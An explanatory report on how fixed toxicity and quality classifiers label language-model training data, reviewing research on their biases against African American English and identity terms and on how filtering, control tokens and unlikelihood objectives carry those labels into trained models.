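# Fixed classifiers as a source of training labels: how their errors and norms pass into language models

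## What is a fixed classifier, and how does it come to label training data?

A fixed classifier is a trained scoring model that developers use without updating it while they train another model on its output. Developers of large language models use such classifiers at several stages. A toxicity detector scores web pages, and developers remove high-scoring pages from the training data. A quality scorer ranks the remaining pages, and later another scoring model grades the partly trained chatbot's answers. Each score acts as a training label, a mark attached to a text that determines whether or how a model learns from it. Classifiers make mistakes, and they reflect the norms of the people who labelled the classifiers' training examples. How far the language model acquires those mistakes and norms is a separate question that is harder to test.

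### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust it to predict each next token a little better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens for one current open model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model writes its own answers, a separate reward model gives each one a numerical score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

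According to *Gemma* (2024), Google used classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text before pretraining its first Gemma models. It then fine-tuned the models on pairs of prompts and responses, and finally applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on labelled, English-only preference data. Automatic judgments therefore shaped both the text the models were trained on and how they answered.

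Loss and perplexity are two common measurements in this field. Loss, which pretraining reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

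### From score to label

A text classifier takes in a piece of text and returns a number. Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, returns a value between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Before these scores can be used to filter a corpus, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the output becomes a yes-or-no label. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) counted a document as toxic from 0.5 upwards. Other studies used 0.7, and many never reported their threshold, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of a decade of research with the tool. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments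 were toxic, a higher share than in any real corpus.

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags an acceptable text and a false negative when it lets an offending one through. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports false positives from Perspective, whose users found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms.

Offending text is usually rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 10,000 toxic ones, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both toxic and acceptable documents. It catches 9,500 toxic documents but also flags 49,500 acceptable ones, so about five out of six documents it removes should have stayed. Losing those 49,500 would hardly matter if they were a random sample of the corpus. The loss does more harm when the classifier has a blind spot, a kind of text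 on which it errs systematically, because the wrong labels are then concentrated on one topic or one group of speakers.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, compared two thresholds for the same toxicity filters, which scored web text sentence by sentence. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but Dolma's developers chose 0.4 because they needed the tokens. The labels in Dolma therefore depend on how much text the developers needed as well as on a view about toxicity.

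### Why developers do not label by hand

Classifiers label training data because there is too much of it for people to read. Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact duplicates. One person reading a page every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 30,000 years to read them all.

The usual answer is to label a small sample carefully and train a small model to imitate those labels on everything else. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a team at the company Hugging Face describes doing this. The team prompted a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using grade-school and middle-school teaching as the standard. They trained a small model to predict those scores on 410,000 of the pages and tested it on the other 50,000. They then ran the small model over 15 trillion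 tokens, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. These contained about 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the total. The small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) of 82% on the test pages, but the correct answers were Llama's own scores, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama rather than with human judgment.

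### The tools that recur

A handful of scoring tools turn up again and again in the research. They differ a good deal in what they learned from.

- Perspective API: Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained the current version on 38 million records, mostly English, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The comments came from the service's own traffic.
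- Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, learned from the data of three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on the website Kaggle, as Hartmann and colleagues note.
- The Dolma filter consists of two small classifiers, one for "hate" and one for sexual or otherwise explicit content. The *Dolma* team trained both on Jigsaw's Toxic Comments data, using fastText, a simple and very fast method of text classification.
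- The C4 blocklist learned from nothing. It is a list of mostly sexual words, and a match is enough to remove a text, whatever the context, as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, explain. Strictly it is no classifier, but it does the same job and makes a useful comparison.
- Quality classifiers score usefulness instead of harm. FineWeb-Edu's learned from Llama's scores, as above. OpenAI trained an earlier one, for GPT-3, to favour pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.
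- Guard models are language models that developers fine-tune to mark text as safe or unsafe. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on fourteen risk categories from its own usage policy. Such models mostly screen the prompts and answers of a running chatbot, but nothing stops a developer from pointing one at training data.
- Reward models learn from preferences. Annotators rank a model's answers, and their judgments then stand in for "human preferences" in general, a step that Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, examine critically.

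The toxicity tools are less independent than the list suggests, because a few crowdsourcing projects shaped much of what the field calls toxicity. Jigsaw built its first competition on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, rated by some 5,000 crowd-workers, and its second on about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut in 2017. The third reused the data from both. According to the TensorFlow catalogue, a comment in the Wikipedia set counts as toxic if a majority of its annotators marked it so, which means the label doesn't record a minority's view. Some developers have also copied Perspective on purpose. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes a toxicity classifier that was trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples and meant to match Perspective, and reports a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of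 scores.

Text quality has no firm definition. *Dolma* described the criteria that quality filters use to select text as "inherently ideological", and preferred simple rules to a quality classifier.

### How common the practice is

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and sorted them by purpose.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on toxicity detection | 83 |
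| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of the tool itself | 18 |

Google and DeepMind reported filtering pretraining text with Perspective, and Cohere reported a related pipeline. The count of 29 is rough, because one person did the initial sorting and the category covers data for aligning models as well as pretraining them. It is also a count of papers, so it is a poor guide to how many commercial models were trained on filtered text.

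Technical reports only partly show which classifiers developers used to filter training data. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 such reports on language models and related datasets. They found that developers used toxicity classifiers for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning, and quality filters for GPT-3 and Gopher, among others. For many models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a harm filter for the pretraining data. The lack of a mention is weak evidence that no filter existed, and they describe a general trend towards disclosing less.

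More recent documents suggest that the practice is routine. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data without naming the tools. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of several languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. This rule removes the same share of documents from each language, however common toxic pages are in it. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, has an optional toxicity filter that first scores text with Detoxify. In the example configuration, the filter keeps text that scores below 0.1, removes text that scores above 0.5, and can use a language model to reassess text in between.

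OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the clearest case of reuse. For these open models, released in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), while the gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The filter therefore probably had to score text more recent than any in the corpus OpenAI first used it on.

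Developers reuse quality classifiers in a similar way. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt for other languages and changed only the mention of the language, so the same idea of a useful school text applies to all of them. Some developers train their own classifiers instead. Reflection AI did so after it tested two widely used older quality classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, and found that they agreed weakly with human judgments. It then kept the new classifiers fixed too, and the filters built on them cut the remaining web text, excluding the non-English part, from 19.5 to 9.7 trillion tokens.

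### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about how classifier errors reach language models often fail to distinguish three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the classifier makes errors, the labels contain those errors, and the trained model's behavior reflects them.

Researchers can check whether a classifier errs by comparing its scores with human verdicts they trust, without involving a language model.

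Whether a classifier's error reaches the labels depends on the corpus and on how the developers used the scores. Dolma's toxicity threshold of 0.4 keeps an acceptable sentence that scores 0.1, but a threshold of 0.0004 would have removed it. In Beam's code data, a low quality score removes a page only if a further rule also applies. Duplicated documents can also multiply errors. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers ran an existing safety classifier over a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in which documents appeared two to seven times. The classifier scored each unique document once per portion of the data, and the pipeline copied the score onto every duplicate, so a single mistake could produce several wrong labels. In an audit of 975 documents labeled "severe", 61% were benign.

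Whether a model trained on a classifier's labels picks up its errors has to be tested on the model itself, most directly by training two models that differ only in their training labels and comparing their behaviour. A wrong label may have little effect if similar text remains elsewhere in the corpus, or if fine-tuning later restores what the filter removed. It may also have a larger effect than its share of the data suggests, if the model generalises from the pattern. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective's errors "propagate into the behaviour and standards of widely deployed LLMs". That may well be right, but theirs is a position paper, and they say their argument about a self-reinforcing loop between filtering and grading rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search.

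## What mistakes do these classifiers make?

Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text more often when it is written in certain dialects or is about certain groups. The best-documented case is text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. The classifiers also miss abuse that avoids familiar insults.

### How dialect became a sign of toxicity

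A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so bias can enter before training starts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found evidence of this in two widely used collections of tweets. Crowd-workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues identified tweets in African American English (AAE) with an existing dialect detector, built from the words of 60 million tweets and US census data on the places they came from. The higher the detector's estimate of the probability that a tweet was in AAE, the more often workers had labelled it offensive in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the larger one (0.35). The way the tweets were selected may explain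 some of this, because the compilers of the smaller collection began by searching for terms from a database of hate speech.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among AAE tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, the first classifier labeled 46.3% offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in white-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in the second collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier's overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, because it was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). This is presumably because workers had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive will usually match the workers. The same classifier also labeled 7.9% of the hateful or offensive white-aligned tweets harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

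These rates probably understate the bias, because the test used the workers' labels as the correct answers. If workers wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the rates don't include that error.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so this check did not rely on the dialect detector. The classifiers labeled tweets by African American users "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. The comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which the researchers acknowledge but did not test.

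Perspective's bias was clearest in paired sentences. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as an equally harmless remark, 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and an AAE greeting with a reclaimed slur scored 90%. Because the meaning stays roughly constant within each pair, they are good evidence about the effect of wording, but Sap and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Results on larger samples were more mixed. In the two labelled collections, Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45. In 100,000 random tweets the correlation was 0.06, which is small but statistically significant. I think the bias comes mostly from how Perspective scores particular words, which are common in collections of offensive tweets and rarer in everyday ones.

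Sap and colleagues tested whether better instructions to annotators could have prevented this, using 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowd-workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% in the group that saw the race. Only the information about race significantly changed whether workers were offended themselves.

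The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker. It provides weaker evidence that the better-informed labels were more accurate, because the instructions also told workers that certain words count as harmless in African American English. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have just followed the instructions or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

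The pattern also appears in toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on the same Jigsaw comments as Dolma's filter. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in mainstream American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for mainstream English, and the average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE. However, the median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the gap, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep most AAE tweets. Ghimire used a model to assign the dialects and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were benign, so the averages show a difference in treatment but not the true false-positive rate.

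### Words without their context

Perspective scores a short text without knowing who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. This makes it hard to distinguish a word's meaning in a given sentence from the contexts it usually appears in. Hartmann and colleagues recount an early evaluation in which Jigsaw found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition on it.

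Other identity terms have similar effects. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) found that Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. Perspective also underrated some Indian insults. A sentence with a common Hindi insult scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. "Presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, also scored very low, although a version that spelled the insult out in ordinary English scored 0.71.

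Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, and identified words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They substituted the nouns and names among these for the word "person" in 33 template sentences, measured how the scores changed, and grouped words that had similar effects. One group for India, which included "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", raised the scores of otherwise mild sentences, but Indian raters judged its words no more offensive than words that barely changed the scores. Raters in Nigeria, however, found the corresponding group more offensive than the researchers had expected, which suggests that outsiders can also misjudge which words are harmless.

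Classifiers can also score the same content differently depending on its language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages across several topics and data sources. On average, moderation based on these scores would affect four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual corpus would therefore remove far more of the German text than of equivalent text in other languages.

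Classifiers also misjudge sentences that use hostile words for a purpose other than hostility. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of tests that contrast hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar. Its developers tested several language-model classifiers that were close to the state of the art at the time, as well as two commercial products, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They did badly on reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves), counter-speech (which repeats hateful language to oppose it), and negated hateful statements. Similarly, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify's own documentation says that profanity counts as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

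Classifiers tend to miss hatred expressed without hostile words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which a reader can recognise only with background knowledge, and that it detects antisemitism only at a basic level. Some of the poor results come from using Perspective to measure something it was not built to measure. For example, its best F1 score against human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was 0.33, but incivility is not the same as toxicity. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation, so a developer who submitted whole web pages would have labelled them by their opening lines.

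Nobody outside Jigsaw can say for certain where Perspective's errors come from, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. The official definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood that people will leave the discussion, but the public part of the labelling scheme let annotators apply the label on either ground. This would make the label broader than the definition suggests. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before they become inaccessible.

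### Filters for web text

Most of this evidence comes from tweets and invented sentences, but pretraining corpora consist mainly of web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters that developers had used or considered for pretraining data. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers, several kinds of quality classifier and language models prompted to rate text. The researchers ran them on 235,490 web documents that a dialect detector had classed as AAE and an equal number in mainstream English, all from the lightly filtered corpus RedPajama-v2.

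Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAE documents worse scores on average than mainstream English documents. To compare filters with different scales, Deas and colleagues standardised each filter's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The difference in average scores isn't a removal rate, because removal also depends on the filter's threshold. If both groups score well above the threshold, the filter keeps nearly everything regardless of the gap, but if the threshold falls between the two groups, even a small gap can lead the filter to remove many documents. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as their model of good text, so formal reference texts evidently don't always lead a filter to score AAE worse.

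Deas and colleagues also estimated how much AAE there is in 12 pretraining corpora and in FineWeb-Edu, their baseline. The detector classed 0.18% of RedPajama-v2 documents as AAE, the highest share they found, and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. FineWeb is a better comparison, because Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu from it for educational value. Its share was about 0.03%, roughly thirty times that of FineWeb-Edu. This difference isn't necessarily an error, since much of the AAE on the web is song lyrics and social media posts, and a scorer built to find school material will reject most of those in any dialect.

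AAE was already rare in RedPajama-v2 before any strict filtering, so classifiers can't be the main reason for its scarcity. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more. They estimate that about a tenth of Americans speak AAE. But many of those speakers presumably write mainstream English on the web.

The dialect detector, which was trained on tweets and works poorly on web pages, is the weak point in all these figures. Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers with training in linguistics check 1,054 documents from the C4 corpus. The annotators found features of AAE in 44.7% of documents that the detector had given a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it had given 0.9 or more. Artists' names such as "Lil Wayne" and lists of search terms often produced the high scores.

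This matters a great deal for the result on the 16 filters, because Deas and colleagues chose documents with a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the detector did worst. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, fewer than a third of the "AAE" documents in the test contained recognisable AAE, and some filters may have scored low because they correctly rejected lists of keywords. The detector's errors could also inflate the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu. The result of 13 out of 16 is therefore suggestive and fits the cleaner evidence from tweets, but it needs repeating on documents whose dialect people have checked.

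### Mentions of transgender people and of Central America

Stranisci and colleagues studied which people filters remove from training data by discarding text that mentions them. They took sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining corpora. They identified mentions of gender and regional origin with word lists, and looked up named people in the database Wikidata. They ran four pretraining filters and three guard models over the sentences. Two of the filters are word lists: Hatebase, which contains slurs, and the Shutterstock list that C4 used, which contains mostly sexual terms. The other two, Dolma's filter and HateBERT, are trained classifiers. HateBERT is a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

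| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | Trained filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Trained filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
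| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

The filters and guard models that Stranisci and colleagues tested did not all over-flag marginalised groups, although the researchers conclude that they did. The Shutterstock list and the three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged them less often than cisgender ones, and Dolma's classifier and HateBERT showed no increase. The pattern for gender was much the same. Shutterstock flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men, while the figures for Dolma's classifier were 25.5% and 23.5%. Among the systems that developers use to filter pretraining data, only the Shutterstock word list clearly over-flagged. The trained classifiers did not over-flag transgender mentions, though HateBERT's result is weak evidence because it flagged almost nothing.

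The rates also combine different kinds of text. A sentence about a transgender person counts as a mention whether it comes from a news report or an advertisement for pornography. If such advertisements make up a larger share of transgender than of cisgender mentions on the web, even a perfect detector of sexual content would flag transgender mentions more often. The Central American figures seem the most likely to be affected by this kind of text. A list of sexual words matches 99.3% of those sentences, and a batch of sexual advertising in the sample is at least as plausible an explanation as hostility to the region.

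The base of the percentages is also unclear. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%. Whatever the explanation, a developer can't use the table to work out what share of ordinary web text about these groups a filter would remove.

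Stranisci and colleagues also had people read 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged and 91.3% of what guard models had flagged. For example, one annotator wanted to keep a description of how warts are examined because people with the condition might need the information. Dolma's classifier was the only filter that had flagged it.

The 88.5% figure is good evidence that filters flag a fair amount of text that a reasonable reader would keep, but it can't establish how much they would wrongly flag in an ordinary sample of web pages. The two annotators were linguistics undergraduates on an internship. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed on about 72% of sentences by chance,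 since both wanted to keep most of them. The researchers also oversampled sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, where some system was bound to be wrong. And they asked whether to remove the text, given the downsides of keeping and removing it, so an annotator could find a sentence toxic and still vote to keep it.

### Quality classifiers have blind spots too

A quality classifier has no list of bad words, but it can still pick up the wrong cue. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied a common design. Developers choose a small reference set of good text and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then keep the web pages that the classifier finds most like the reference set. If the classifier worked perfectly, its score for a document *x* would be

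*s(x)* = *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*)),

where the two *p* terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. A document twice as probable in the reference set as on the web scores two thirds. The score depends only on this ratio, so any feature that differs between the two collections can raise or lower it, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

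One classifier learned to treat short texts as good ones. Its reference set of good texts was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT models, and these texts are shorter than typical web documents. Nait Saada and colleagues first tried to correct the bias by changing the lengths of the OpenOrca texts in the training examples, but it disappeared only when they also chose shorter web pages as the examples of ordinary text. A classifier trained with a different reference set, KnowledgePile, did not have the problem. The bias therefore depends on the pairing of reference set and web corpus, and a developer would have to check for it again whenever either changed.

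Length also complicates the dialect result. The AAE documents that Deas and colleagues ran through the 16 filters were on average about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, so a filter that responds to length could have scored them higher or lower for that reason alone.

### What the filters get right

Filters also remove a good deal of text that AAE speakers themselves would not want a model to learn from. The evidence comes from the C4 word list, which is much cruder than a trained classifier. Deas and colleagues found that the list removed about 37% of the documents that the detector had classed as AAE, compared with roughly 8% of all documents. When the three AAE-speaking annotators judged texts from C4 without the list, they found 48.1% inappropriate for a language model to generate and 40.7% likely to reinforce stereotypes. With the list applied, the shares were 28.9% and 24.5%.

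Text with features of AAE does not always represent the people who speak it. The annotators thought that 51% of such texts in the filtered corpus were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. Keeping more text of this kind would raise the share of AAE in a corpus without better representing AAE speakers.

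Hartmann and colleagues, who are among Perspective's sharpest critics, note that it performed poorly in realistic tests but still outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers. They add that its failures are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse, but outsiders can't check them.

The judgments about what is inappropriate are less reliable than the percentages make them look. The annotators agreed well on whether a text contained AAE (a kappa of 0.75), but hardly at all on whether it was appropriate (0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype (-0.02). Deas and colleagues had deliberately left "appropriate" and "stereotype" undefined to capture personal views. The three annotators all spoke the same dialect and had a background in linguistics, but they would have filtered the corpus in three different ways.

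## How does a label change what the model learns?

A wrong label affects a language model through the training objective, the formula whose value training increases. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, the objective can leave the sentence out of training, teach the model that it is an example of bad text, make the model less likely to produce its words, or only reduce its influence.

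Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared these options on the same data. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. For the toxicity experiment they drew 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of text. Detoxify scored the documents sentence by sentence, because it had been trained mostly on short comments. Each sentence's reward, *R*, was the negative of Detoxify's estimated probability that it was toxic, so a probability of 0.9 gave a reward of −0.9.

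### What happens to a wrongly flagged sentence

Standard pretraining does not use the score. It maximizes log *π*(*x*), the log-probability that the model *π* gives to a document *x*. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of the document's tokens, so raising it is the same as lowering the loss.

Filtering keeps this formula for some documents and replaces it with zero for the others:

*L*(*x*) = log *π*(*x*) if the average *R* of the document's sentences is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise.

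A document with an objective of zero has no effect on the model. The filter removes whole documents, so when it wrongly flags a passage, the model also loses the harmless text around it. Korbak and colleagues list a threshold of 0.00078, which must be a toxicity probability, since the rewards are never positive. At that threshold, one sentence with a score of 0.9 can remove a document of 1,100 sentences, even if all the others score zero. The documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so a single high-scoring false positive could remove almost any of them. Korbak and colleagues then repeated the remaining documents until the model had processed the full 3.32 billion tokens, which gave extra weight to the kinds of text the filter had kept.

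Conditional training removes nothing. It puts a control token *c* before each sentence, "good" if the reward reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't, and trains the model on the whole sequence:

*L*(*x*) = log *π*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …).

The model learns a wrongly flagged sentence as thoroughly as any other, but it learns it as an example of text that follows the "bad" token. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" token and prevented it from producing either token. During training, they left the token off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

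Here, sentences scoring above 0.00056 got the "bad" token, so it covered many that nobody would call toxic. The median AAE tweet in Ghimire's test scored about 0.05 on a related classifier, so it would get the "bad" token, as would plenty of harmless text in mainstream English.

Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally and turns the objective around for bad ones:

*L*(*x*) = Σ<sub>good sentences</sub> log *π*(sentence) + *α* Σ<sub>tokens in bad sentences</sub> log(1 − *π*(token)).

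Each probability depends on the preceding text, and *α* sets the strength of the second term (it was 1 for toxicity). For a flagged sentence, training lowers the probability of every token in it. The penalty is largest for the tokens the model was surest of. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3, while one with 0.01 contributes only about −0.01. Much of the penalty therefore falls on predictable words, whether or not they had anything to do with the flag. A wrongly flagged dialect sentence would teach the model to avoid the dialect's ordinary grammar as well as the word that triggered the classifier. This may also be why the unlikelihood model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage.

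Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. It multiplies each sentence's contribution by a weight that depends on the reward:

*L*(*x*) = Σ log *π*(sentence) · exp(*R*/*β*).

With *β* = 1, the value used for toxicity, a sentence that Detoxify scores 0 (certainly harmless) has a weight of 1, and one that it scores 1 (certainly toxic) has a weight of 0.37. A false positive therefore reduces a sentence's influence by at most 63%. But any score above 0 reduces the weight, and a score of 0.3 lowers it to 0.74. A variant called advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the reward that the model predicts at that point in the document, so a sentence whose score matches the prediction keeps its full weight.

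### How well the labels work

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The mean toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Filtering produced the second-largest reduction, and unlikelihood training also reduced the score considerably. The two weighting methods made little difference. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended.

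Conditional training also reduced general ability only slightly. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the conditionally trained model averaged 71.4 points, compared with 72.1 for the standard model and 71.0 for the filtered one. Unlikelihood training led to 68.8 points and reward-weighted regression to 58.2. A developer who has these numbers will choose conditional training or filtering, so those two objectives matter most for inheritance. Using the labels throughout pretraining also had more effect than introducing them only during fine-tuning.

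The drop in score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is strong evidence that a classifier's labels shape what a model writes. It doesn't show whether the model also learned the classifier's mistakes, because Detoxify produced both the labels and the scores. A model that avoided only insults could get the same score as one that also avoided harmless dialect. The conditionally trained and filtered models used a less varied vocabulary than the standard one, which is equally consistent with a loss of dialect or a loss of swearing.

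### Labels on part of the data

Developers can get much of the effect without labelling all the training data. Korbak and colleagues note that a follow-up project, Google's language model PaLM 2, had good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), an audit of PaLM 2, adds that Google reported using Perspective scores in training. The audit compared PaLM 2's safety ratings with Perspective's scores on 12,700 texts, found a correlation, and conjectured that flaws in PaLM 2's ratings came from Perspective. The correlation only weakly supports this, since two systems that both recognise toxic text will agree anyway.

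In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested plain-English labels on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They added an opening such as "This is a toxic post" to 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more, and a non-toxic equivalent to 90% of those that scored below 0.1. The other samples, about 65% of the total, carried no label. When the researchers began each prompt with the non-toxic opening, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 61% lower than for an ordinary model. Removing the samples that scored 0.5 or more from the training data lowered it by only 17%.

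The unlabelled middle band protects some over-scored text. A harmless dialect passage that scores 0.3 isn't labelled toxic, but it isn't labelled non-toxic either. Developers use the non-toxic opening when they want the model to write, so dialect that the classifier moderately over-scores would still become rarer in the model's output.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labeled only the text that a classifier flagged as unsafe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a special tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each flagged segment. Unflagged text never contained the tag, so the model learned to predict where the tag would appear and, in doing so, acquired an approximate copy of the classifier. The researchers used this copy when the model generated text. At every step, they compared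 several possible continuations and discarded the half after which the tag was most likely to come next.

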